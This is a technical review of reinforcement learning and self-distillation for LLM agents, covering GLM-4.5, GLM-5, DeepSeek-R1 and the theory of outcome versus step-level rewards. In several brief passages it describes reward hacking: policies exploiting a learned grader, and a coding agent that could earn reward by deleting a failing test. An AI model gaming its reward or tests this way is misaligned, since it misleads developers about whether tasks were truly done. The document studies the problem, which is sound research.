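
*GLM-4.5* prints the objective for its agent training as

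$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)\big)\Big]$$

where x is a task, y_i is one of K runs at it, r is the reward and r̄ is the group's average reward. This cannot be the formula that the team used. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so the expression is zero for every group. For the bug with the empty column, where two of eight runs pass, it gives 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. The policy π_θ does not appear in it either.

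The usual form multiplies each deviation by the log-probability of the run:

$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)\big)\sum_{n}\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,n}\mid h_{i,n})\Big]$$

This objective is the group-mean rule without division by the standard deviation, summed over the model's own tokens. It omits the log-probability, which is almost certainly a misprint. *GLM-5* repeats the omission, then gives a more detailed objective that includes the term.

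### Finding problems of the right difficulty

For the hard problems in its reasoning training, the GLM-4.5 team chose ones that the model failed in all of 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512 (pass@8 = 0 and pass@512 > 0). In a test on a smaller model, scores on a mathematics competition kept rising after the switch to these problems, but levelled off when training stayed on moderately difficult ones. The team used only problems with verified answers at this stage, which is sensible because a wrong answer key also makes a problem look very hard.

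Eight attempts measure difficulty only roughly. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails eight attempts in a row 43% of the time, so the selected set probably included many problems that were only fairly hard. This may have helped, because a group of eight runs contains a success only 8% of the time when the true pass rate is 1%.

The method suits mathematics better than agent tasks. Making 512 attempts at each of 10,000 software tasks would take more than five million runs. For GLM-5's reasoning training, the team instead looked for problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but stronger models from OpenAI and Google could. It also used groups of 32 attempts per problem. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of that size contains at least one success 28% of the time.

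### Grading individual function calls

GLM-4.5's training included some step-level supervision. For tasks with a clear procedure, the team annotated the correct function call at every turn. Given the task and the earlier calls, the model had to produce the next one. It received a reward of 1 if the function's name and every parameter matched the annotation, and 0 otherwise.

Exact matching works where only one call is right, such as looking up an order by its number. It is too strict for the agent repairing the empty-column bug, which could reasonably start by reading the file or by reproducing the crash. If the annotation listed only one of these steps, exact matching would penalise the other.

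The team gave a different reason for adding end-to-end rewards. They argued that step-wise training breaks a task into a fixed series of decisions, so the model never has to continue from the results of its own choices and cannot learn to explore or plan. With end-to-end rewards, the model carried out the whole task, in some cases talking to another language model that played the user. It earned a reward of 1 only if all its calls had the right format and it completed the task, as judged by fixed rules or a language model. The argument is plausible, but *GLM-4.5* does not test it by comparing the two kinds of reward on the same tasks.

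### DeepSeek-R1's middle stage

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models trained from the same base model. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with GRPO alone, rewarding correct final answers and the required format. Over 10,400 steps, its success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

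DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Next it sampled several answers per question from the resulting model, kept the correct ones, and used them to fine-tune the original base model. It finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. The data for the second fine-tuning included about 600,000 samples of the model's own reasoning and 200,000 other samples, such as writing and factual questions. DeepSeek also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, so its filter selected for style as well as correctness.

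| Benchmark | Cold start | First reinforcement learning | Base model fine-tuned afresh | Second reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

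After the fresh start, the model scored slightly higher on AIME than the model that had generated its reasoning data, even though it had not been trained with reinforcement learning itself. Fine-tuning on filtered outputs can therefore carry the gains of reinforcement learning over to a fresh model, which GLM-4.5's loop also requires. Creating the fine-tuning data took only 5,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for training R1-Zero.

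It is less clear that the model's own outputs caused the improvements at this stage. DeepSeek credits the large gain in code editing to added software-engineering data, and the score on Chinese exams fell by 5.5 points. The AIME score also doesn't show that mathematics needs the extra stages, because R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning alone, scored within two points of the final model. On code editing, however, R1-Zero scored only 12.2%.

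DeepSeek also compared imitation with reinforcement learning in a smaller model. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model on the same 800,000 samples and another with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The first scored 72.6% on AIME and the second scored 47.0%. The samples came from a much larger model, so this was ordinary distillation, but the result suggests that imitating good reasoning takes far less effort than discovering it.

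### Why DeepSeek rejected step-level reward models

DeepSeek also tried reward models that grade individual steps, and it gave three reasons for not using them in large-scale training. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, their correctness is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, the policy learns to exploit a learned grader, and retraining the grader takes more computation. DeepSeek found such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches. It published no figures for the failed attempts and cautioned that they do not prove the approach unworkable.

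The first objection is weaker for agents, because a run divides naturally at each tool call. The second still holds, and the third applies to any learned grader, including one that looks only at the final result. DeepSeek also avoided learned graders of final results for reasoning tasks. In one run with a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

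The supplement to the version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), compares GRPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that uses a second network to predict the reward. In PPO, a setting called λ controls how much the advantages depend on predictions made later in the answer. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on mathematics problems at the common default of 0.95, but nearly matched it at 1.0, where the actual result replaces those later predictions. DeepSeek attributes this to the difficulty of predicting the result from a partial answer, since a model that reflects on its work may later revise what it wrote. The same difficulty arises with agents that undo their own edits.

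However, R1 was hardly an agent. It could not use search engines or calculators, and DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, R1 scored only 7.2 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. DeepSeek suggested that future versions could use filtered self-training on software tasks, or run evaluations asynchronously so that training would not have to wait for them.

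### What GLM-5 changed

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University developed asynchronous training much further in *GLM-5* (February 2026), which presents new asynchronous algorithms as its advance on the earlier model's agent training. The final result still determined the reward. The main changes were in how runs reached the training process and what distillation was used for.

Agent runs vary greatly in length, so expensive processors sit idle if every update waits for the slowest run. GLM-4.5's system had already separated generating runs from training on them. In GLM-5's system, one set of processors generated runs continuously and sent a batch for training whenever it had enough runs. Another set updated the model and returned the new weights at regular intervals. A long run could therefore come from several versions of the model, with one writing the first ten turns and a newer one the next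 twenty.

This complicates the update, which compares each token's current probability with its probability at the time of sampling. Calculating the old probabilities afterwards would require keeping many old versions of the model. The team instead recorded each token's probability as the agent wrote it, and used

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_n\big[f(\rho_n)\,\hat A_n\log\pi_\theta(y_n\mid h_n)\big],\qquad \rho_n=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_n\mid h_n)}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(y_n\mid h_n)}$$

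where π_rollout is the recorded probability. The function f equals ρ while ρ is between two fixed limits, and zero outside them.

Suppose a passing run contains a token that had a probability of 0.5 when the agent wrote it and now has 0.3, a ratio of 0.6. GRPO's ordinary clipping would still allow the update to raise the token's probability. With limits of 0.8 and 1.28, which match the clipping range in GLM-5's reasoning training, the new rule excludes the token from the update. Training loses some information but avoids large updates based on outdated behaviour.

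The team also discarded whole runs if their oldest part came from a version of the model too far behind the current one. This rule probably affects the longest runs most, since they have the most time to become outdated. If so, the agent gets less training on the tasks that take longest. Runs that failed because the environment crashed added noise, so the team removed them too. If more than half of a group remained, the team repeated some of the valid runs to fill the gaps. Otherwise, it dropped the group.

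Distillation now served mainly to prevent forgetting. GLM-5 went through reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general conversation, and each stage could erode skills from the ones before. In a final stage, the team used saved versions from earlier stages as teachers. The current model answered questions from a teacher's training set, and each token it wrote received the advantage

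$$\hat A_n=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_n\mid h_n)}{\pi_\theta(y_n\mid h_n)}$$

This is the same log-ratio as in self-distillation with privileged information, but the teacher gets no extra information. The teacher is useful because it still has a skill that the current model has partly lost. The method needs only one answer per question because it compares the model with a teacher, not with other attempts. Every token gets its own weight, which measures agreement with an earlier model rather than whether the token helped solve the task.

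The GLM-5 team still used filtered self-training, relying on expert models and filtering to improve its fine-tuning data. It made one useful change, which was to keep any mistakes in a run in the context but exclude them from the loss. An agent trained this way can learn to undo a wrong edit without also learning to make one. *GLM-5* does not explain how the team located the mistakes, which it had to do before it could exclude them.

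### Similar recipes in 2026

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents in the physical world, follows DeepSeek's plan closely. Its developers collected about a million filtered outputs after a first stage of reinforcement learning, trained a fresh model on them, and used that model to begin a second stage. Their reason for doing this is clearer than the one given in *GLM-4.5*. Reinforcement learning improves reasoning, they say, but is an expensive way to extend it, so they used the improved model to produce a large and broad set of examples. They also favoured questions on which the accepted attempts agreed, to exclude lucky guesses, but this does little to exclude flawed methods that reliably produce the right answer.

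Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its model MAI-Thinking-1 kept improving over many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, including code-focused training that it tracked with SWE-bench Verified. The improvement was "log-linear", meaning that each doubling of the training brought roughly the same gain. The company's announcement, *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, emphasises that it did not distil the model from other companies' models. According to *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a set of Chinese notes on the technical report, Microsoft used self-distillation during reinforcement learning to recover or prolong the improvement. This resembles the use of self-distillation at a plateau in GLM-4.5's training.

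### Can anyone isolate the self-distillation step?

GLM-5 has about twice as many parameters as GLM-4.5, and its developers trained it on more text, so the two models differ in more than their agent training. The scaffold also affects scores. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, GLM-5's score rose from 55.3% to 62.0% when the team hid all but the five most recent tool results, without changing the weights.

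Scores tracked over a single training run are better evidence, because the starting model stays the same. R1-Zero's rise on AIME convincingly shows that reinforcement learning with outcome rewards can work. MAI-Thinking-1's curves are harder to interpret if the training also included self-distillation.

A proper test of self-distillation would take two copies of one partly trained model and give each the same amount of computation. One copy would continue with reinforcement learning, and the other would go through self-distillation first. *GLM-4.5* presents controlled tests of its difficulty schedule, output length and method of averaging the loss, but not of self-distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* and *GLM-5* do not report such a test either.

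*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separately measured the effect of one round of filtered self-training before any reinforcement learning. The researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter model ten times on each task, kept 6,548 successful runs and trained the model on them once. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 11% to about 20%. The original model's main problem was badly formatted commands, and the researchers excluded turns with formatting errors from the loss. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning the format, so further rounds might not help as much.

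*daVinci-Agency* (2026) tests the effect of filtering by fine-tuning GLM-4.6, a later model in the same family, on 1,181 of its own agent runs, either unfiltered or filtered. Training on unfiltered runs lowered the model's average score across five benchmarks to 0.205, while training on the same number of filtered runs raised it slightly, to 0.421. About half of the difference between the two versions comes from one benchmark, on which the score was 0.090 without filtering and 0.618 with it, but the filtered version did better on all five. This is strong evidence that filtering matters for a large agent, though it does not show what happens when self-distillation alternates with reinforcement learning.

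The closest test of that alternation is in *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), which describes an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and text but is not an agent. With direct reinforcement learning, the model averaged 60.37 on mathematics benchmarks. A version that went through a round of filtered self-training and then a second phase of reinforcement learning averaged 62.24. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from the additional reinforcement learning.

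## What theory says about learning from outcomes and from one's own outputs

The developers' reports describe models that could already pass some of their training tasks. An agent's chance of passing falls quickly as tasks get longer, and much of the theory is about what an agent can still learn when that chance is small.

### The arithmetic of length

If each turn succeeds with probability 0.95, turns are independent, and any error ruins the run, an agent completes a 50-turn task with probability 0.95^50, or 7.7%, and a 100-turn task with probability 0.6%. The probability that all eight runs in a group fail is 53% at 50 turns and 95% at 100, and a group with no successes gives no training signal.

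The grades also become less informative. If a run passes with probability p, its grade carries on average at most

$$I(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 0.39 bits at 50 turns and 0.05 at 100. A failure at 100 turns is almost certain in advance, so it reveals very little. A pass is worth 7.4 bits, but only about one run in 169 provides it. A separate grade for every turn would carry up to 0.29 bits per turn, or 14 bits over 50 turns.

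Agents can undo a bad edit, so the assumption that any error ruins the run is too pessimistic. If the agent repairs 80% of its errors, only 1% of turns do lasting damage. It then completes 37% of 100-turn tasks, and all eight runs fail only 3% of the time. Repairs take turns, so the real gain is somewhat smaller. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 model with a similar number by a newer model, and found that the newer one adapted to its mistakes much better and repeated failed actions less often.

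A constant failure rate at first seemed to fit real agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time explained results on a set of research-engineering tasks. Ord suggested that this was because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the task. Later analyses found a failure rate that declines with task length, and Ord changed his mind, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts. The measurements in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also suggest a declining rate. With a constant rate, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time, but the measured ratio was between a quarter and a sixth.

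This doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of turns on half of all tasks and at 91% on the other half. It completes 31% of 50-turn tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would complete 9% of 100-turn tasks (31% squared). It actually completes 18%, because nearly all its successes come from the easier half. The failure rate therefore seems to decline, even though it is constant within each task.

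Some agents do worse than a constant failure rate predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks. A constant failure rate would give it 33% on tasks about four times as long, but it passed only 22%. The average over all ten models fell more slowly, from 76% to 51%. The simple formula is therefore a rough guide to how success falls with task length, and it can overestimate or underestimate a particular agent's success.

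### When a final grade is nearly as good as step grades

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the advantage of step grades over final ones is much smaller than the comparison of 14 bits with 0.39 suggests. Learning from outcomes then requires at most a polynomial factor more runs than learning from step rewards. This means the factor grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of turns H, such as H or H², rather than doubling with every turn.

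The learner has a fixed set of runs, each labelled with the sum of its step rewards, but cannot see the individual rewards. It searches a given class of reward functions for the one whose sums best match the labels, uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards, and passes the completed data to any algorithm that needs step rewards.

Whether this works depends on coverage, which measures how well the data represent the behaviour that the developer wants. Let π_off be the policy that collected the runs and π the policy to be assessed. Let d(s, a) be the probability that a run reaches state s and takes action a there. Step coverage and run coverage are

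$$C_{\text{step}}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s,a)},\qquad C_{\text{run}}=\max_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(\tau)}$$

and smaller values are better. Imagine a form with 50 unrelated boxes, where each box has two options. If the data come from random choices and the desired policy always picks the right option, each right choice appears in half of the runs, so C_step is 2. A whole run with 50 right choices has a probability of one in 2^50, so C_run is about 10^15.

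The theorem needs only the smaller number. With n runs, the error in estimating a policy's expected reward is at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

The proof is difficult because errors in the learned step rewards could cancel. The learner might overvalue one step and undervalue another, so that the total reward is correct on the old runs but wrong on a new policy's runs. Suppose two openings, A and B, lead to the same state, from which the agent can finish in two ways, C and D. If the state contains everything from the past that affects the future, the choice of finish cannot depend on the opening, so all four combinations occur in the data. For the errors to cancel in A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D alike, A and B must have the same error, and so must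 C and D. The total error up to a commonly visited state is therefore nearly the same however the agent got there. A new policy can accumulate a large error only by visiting states that are rare in the data, and C_step limits how often it does so.

Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that the number of runs needed grows as H⁴ when each run of H steps has a single label for its total reward. The known lower bound with step rewards grows as H³. The additional factor of H is unavoidable, even with only two possible actions and a fully predictable environment. For a 50-turn task, this suggests about 50 times as many runs, up to constants. That would take about as many labels as grading all 50 turns of each run in the smaller set, so the extra runs would add computing time but not labelling.

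### Pass-or-fail grades and weak agents

With a summed label, the learner would see that an agent filled in 43 of the 50 boxes correctly. Most agent tasks give only a pass or a fail, which is closer to multiplying the step rewards, because one lasting error makes the product zero. Ren and Xie prove that learning can then require on the order of 2^H runs, even when C_step is at most 2. In the form example, every run with a wrong box gets the same zero, and nearly all random runs contain one. By their bound, reliable learning needs at least 262,144 runs for 20 boxes and about 3 × 10^14 for 50.

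This does not contradict Jia and colleagues. One can write a pass-or-fail grade as a sum of step rewards in which only the last can be nonzero, but then the last state must record whether any earlier step went wrong. The desired policy always ends in the error-free state, while random choices end there once in 2^50 runs, so step coverage is as bad as run coverage.

The same calculation shows when coverage is a reasonable assumption. An agent that gets each turn right 95% of the time completes 50 turns without an error in about one of every 13 runs, so its own runs cover success well. At 100 turns, the rate falls to about one in 169, which requires much more sampling but is still feasible. An agent that gets only 70% of turns right needs about 56 million runs on average to complete 50 turns without an error once, so coverage fails in practice.

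Language models raise a further problem, which Jia and colleagues acknowledge when discussing training on preferences. If the state is the entire text so far, step coverage essentially reduces to run coverage, because the last state contains the whole run. The argument with openings A and B depends on different runs reaching the same state, which two transcripts almost never do. Two coding agents may produce identical files by different routes, but their contexts still differ, so they may act differently afterwards. We can therefore take little direct reassurance from the theorem about long agent runs.

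These results concern data already collected, but reinforcement learning lets the agent gather more. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent can learn efficiently from only the total reward for each attempt if it explores deliberately and the environment allows good coverage. Their algorithm repeatedly adopts the most optimistic estimate of rewards that roughly fits the data, then tests it. GRPO doesn't explore in this way. The paper also shows that outcomes can be uninformative even when tasks are short. It constructs a two-step problem with d relevant features in which outcome-only learning needs exponentially many samples in d, while learning from step rewards needs only about d².

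Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a setting closer to actual language-model training, though they train only a final linear layer and each prompt has exactly one correct response. If the starting model produces that response with probability α, the number of graded attempts a simple policy-gradient method needs grows roughly as 1/α. For prompts where the model does no better than guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Step rewards avoid this exponential growth because the learner can check each partial response before continuing. In the form with 50 boxes, checking one box at a time finds every right answer in 50 checks.

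### Turning final results into step rewards

If restarting a task from the middle is possible, final results can also supply the step rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that the right quantity to use is the advantage of a step under some policy μ:

$$A^{\mu}(s,a)=Q^{\mu}(s,a)-V^{\mu}(s)$$

Here Q is the value of the step if the agent follows μ afterwards, and V is the expected final result if it follows μ from state s. The advantages along a run telescope, so on average they add up to the new policy's expected result minus μ's. Since μ's expected result is constant, a policy that maximises total advantage also maximises the final result. This holds for any μ, even a poor one.

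Using Q itself as the step reward can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the agent fixing the bug with the empty column has two turns left. It can reproduce the crash, after which one of two edits will pass and the other will fail. Or it can apply a workaround, after which it passes 90% of the time whatever it does next. The policy μ chooses at random.

| Choices | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages | Chance of passing |
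|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the crash, right edit | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Reproduce the crash, wrong edit | 0.5 + 0.0 = 0.5 | −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Workaround, either edit | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.2 + 0.0 = 0.2 | 0.9 |

The sum of Q is higher for the workaround because it counts the agent's expected future reward twice. The sum of the advantages ranks the choices correctly, but each advantage depends on what μ would have done. The best first step therefore has a negative advantage here, and an agent that looked only one step ahead would avoid it.

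Advantages do not solve the problem of weak agents. If μ fails from every state it reaches, as with the timing fault in the earlier example, every advantage is zero. Small advantages also take many samples to estimate. If one action leads to success 50% of the time and another 55%, the agent needs about 800 restarts with each action before the expected difference is twice its standard error.

### When the transcript omits what mattered

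More data does not always help. Zhang gives an example in which the text history, the action and the final result are not enough to tell even whether the action helped or hurt.

Suppose that a build server has two configurations, each active half of the time. A dashboard shows the agent which one is active, but the saved transcript omits the dashboard. The agent clears the server's cache in configuration B, leaves it alone in configuration A, and passes every time. There are two possible explanations:

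- Clearing the cache is necessary in B and harmless in A. Always clearing it would give a pass rate of 100%, and never clearing it 50%, so clearing helps by 50 percentage points on average.
- Clearing the cache is unnecessary in B and would break the build in A. Always clearing it would give 50%, and never clearing it 100%, so clearing hurts by 50 points.

Both explanations produce exactly the same transcripts and results. No method of analysing them can tell which is true, however many runs it has.

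The example depends on a link between the agent's choice and something missing from the log. If the log contains everything the model saw, and the model sampled its choice from its own probabilities, the hidden configuration can have influenced the choice only through the log. Comparing many runs with the same history would then give the right average effect. In practice, long histories rarely repeat. Memory systems can also change what the model sees without leaving a trace in the log, and training on runs by people or other agents carries the same risk.

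Restoring the full state removes the ambiguity. If a developer can return the server to the same condition, try both actions, and continue in the same way each time, the difference in average results is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. Feeding the old transcript back to the model isn't enough because it doesn't restore the server. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods Zhang examined in detail, only ten explicitly dealt with information missing from the log.

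### Denoising and forgetting over repeated rounds

A different question is whether errors shrink or accumulate when a model is trained repeatedly on its own outputs. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, answer it exactly for a simple case, linear regression with more features (p) than examples (n). The first version learns from noisy labels. In each later round, the current version labels a fresh set of inputs, without added noise, and a new version learns from those labels alone. The process uses no filter, reward or new outside information.

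With fewer examples than features, each new version can recover only part of the previous one. Directions in which the inputs vary strongly tend to survive, while others shrink. If the true signal lies along one strong direction, the error after t rounds is the sum of a forgetting term B and a noise term V:

$$B_t=r^2s\Big(1-\Big(\frac{s}{s+\tau}\Big)^{t+1}\Big)^2,\qquad V_t=\frac{V_{t-1}}{1+\tau}+\tau r^2\frac{s^{2t+1}}{(s+\tau)^{2t+2}}$$

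Here r² is the size of the signal, s is the variance of the inputs along the signal's direction (it is 1 in every other direction), and τ is p/n − 1. The noise term starts at σ²/τ + τsr²/(s+τ)², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the original labels.

With s = 25, τ = 1, r² = 1 and σ² = 4, each round keeps 96% of the signal but only half of the inherited noise. The total error falls from 4.07 to 1.09 after three rounds, then rises to 3.11 after ten. Forgetting causes 1% of the error at the start, about half after three rounds and nearly all after ten, and with enough rounds the model loses all of the signal.

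This U-shaped curve doesn't always appear. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, signal and noise shrink at the same rate, and error only rises or only falls. If there are more examples than features, each version copies the last perfectly, so nothing changes. Wu and colleagues also trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on images where some of the labels were wrong. With moderate label noise, the error again fell and then rose, while with heavy noise it fell for longer.

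The setting Wu and colleagues study differs greatly from filtered self-training of an agent, and they list filtering among the extensions still needed. A test suite adds information about the task in every round, while their model receives none after the start, so an agent need not forget everything. But it could still lose useful methods that rarely appear in its training data. If 5% of passing runs at a task use an unusual method and the developer keeps two passing runs, there is about a 90% chance that neither uses it. Similar tasks may preserve the method, but if it disappears from all of them, the filter cannot bring it back.

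### Sharpening what a model can already recognise

Training a model on its own outputs without outside feedback cannot create information, yet it sometimes improves performance. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this as sharpening, in which training moves probability towards responses that the model itself rates highly. This can help because a model may be better at recognising a good response than at producing one. The gain is computational, since the trained model directly produces responses that it could previously find only by searching.

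In their main example, a response's score is the probability that the original model assigns to the whole sequence. Finding the highest-scoring sequence is harder than choosing the most likely token at each step. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A there are three equally likely continuations, and after B there is only one. The most likely complete response starts with B and has a probability of 40%, compared with 20% for each response that starts with A. But choosing the most likely first token leads to A.

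The number of samples needed for sharpening again depends on coverage. Here coverage is the average of 1/π(y*), where π(y*) is the original model's probability of producing its own top-rated response y*. If that probability is 0.2, it takes five samples on average to find y*, and if it is 0.001, it takes a thousand. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that sampling many responses, keeping the best-rated one and fine-tuning on it is close to the best possible method of this type. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can need fewer samples when the model class has suitable structure.

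Self-ratings can also reinforce mistakes. If the model's top-rated response is wrong, perfect sharpening makes the model give that wrong response every time. A correct test suite would reject the response, so filtered self-training can correct confident errors that self-rating would strengthen. Both methods still depend on good responses appearing in the samples.

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning on checked answers also works mostly by sharpening. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) discusses a method that samples responses in proportion to a power of their original probability. For example, squaring turns odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1. Without any training, the method matched strong reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which suggests that the original model already had much of the ability that training seemed to add.

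Average reward can rise even as the best response becomes less likely. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call this coverage collapse and prove that it can happen with exact gradients and a good starting model. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and probabilities of 5%, 60% and 35%. A policy-gradient step raises the second response's underlying score (logit) about nine times as fast as the first's, because the model produces the second much more often. Average reward goes up, but the best response loses probability. In their worst case, recovering the best response takes exponentially many steps.

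With a single task, a pass-or-fail reward and exact gradients, training cannot lower the chance of a best response, because that chance is the average reward. It could fall if the reward gives partial credit, such as for passing most of the tests, or if tasks share the same weights and progress on common tasks lowers the pass rate on rare ones. The proposed remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from a recent version of itself, which is updated regularly, instead of from the original model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that this preserves coverage for a simplified class of models that produce single responses, but the proof does not cover long agent runs.

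### Predictions that experiments can test

If poor coverage is the main obstacle, tasks that an agent never solves should stay unsolved under outcome supervision. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested a simple version of this prediction by rewarding models only for producing a particular quotation. Models that never produced it at the start earned no reward and learned nothing. Agents may still learn to solve tasks they initially always fail, because skills learned on one task can transfer to another. Most of these theorems leave out such transfer.

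The theory also predicts that step grades help more as the number of turns grows and less as the agent's pass rate rises. Controlled experiments can test this by using longer tasks while keeping each turn equally hard. If step grades help just as much on long tasks that the agent usually passes, coverage cannot fully explain their benefit.

If training works by sharpening, it should raise the chance of success on a single attempt more than the chance of at least one success in many attempts, and it may lower the latter. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) found this pattern in agent tasks. The original models were far less accurate on one attempt, but given enough attempts they often solved more tasks than the trained versions. Training had pushed tasks towards being always solved or never solved. Measuring only single-attempt success would not reveal this loss.

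The regression model predicts that performance improves over the first rounds of self-distillation and then declines, and that more rounds are useful when the initial data are noisier. Comparing filtered with unfiltered training over the same number of rounds would show whether fresh test results prevent the decline. The experiments also need a better measure of success than the check used in training, because the theorems do not distinguish reward hacking from real success.

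## Controlled comparisons of final-outcome and step-level supervision

Researchers first compared step-level and final-outcome supervision on mathematics problems, where each line of a written solution counts as a step, and later on agents that use tools.

### Right answers and wrong reasoning in school mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of final-outcome and step-level supervision. The study used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of school math problems with whole-number answers, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems for which human raters found at least one wrong step in the written solution.

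One version of the model learned to imitate human-written solutions, which counts as step-level supervision because a person supplied every step. The other started with five worked examples in its prompt and then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer, as in STaR. In the test, each version generated 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer.

The two versions had similar final-answer error rates, 22.3% for imitation and 23.5% for outcome supervision. Their reasoning error rates differed more, at 11.4% and 19.8%. One solution from the outcome-trained model included the claim that there are "2 days in a day" and still reached the correct number of face masks. Raters often disagreed about what counts as a mistake. Counting only the mistakes that both raters saw lowers the reasoning error rates to 4.8% and 7.9%, and counting those that either rater saw raises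 them to 18.0% and 31.7%. Imitation has the lower rate in both cases.

This comparison varies the training data as well as the grading, because one version learned from text written by people and the other from text it wrote itself. Uesato and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by comparing two reward models. The outcome reward model learned from automatic answer checks to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be correct. The step reward model also learned from human labels marking the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions.

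| Training of the solver | How it chose among 96 solutions | Final-answer error (%) | Reasoning error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Own solutions that the outcome reward model preferred | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | Step reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
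| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning with the step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

When reinforcement learning started from human solutions, the choice of reward model made practically no difference. The two reward models differed only mildly, though, because the step reward model began as a copy of the outcome reward model and was trained on few human labels.

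Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's predictions agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with the answer checks it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier for the model than working out the answer. Training on solutions that this reward model preferred cut reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human step labels. The researchers warn that these results may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. A coding agent, by contrast, can earn its reward through a bad step, such as deleting a failing test.

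### Identical solutions with different labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems, from the MATH dataset, and many more labels. One fixed model wrote all the solutions. The researchers trained reward models to rank these solutions and measured how often the top-ranked one had the correct answer. They never used the grades to train the model that wrote the solutions.

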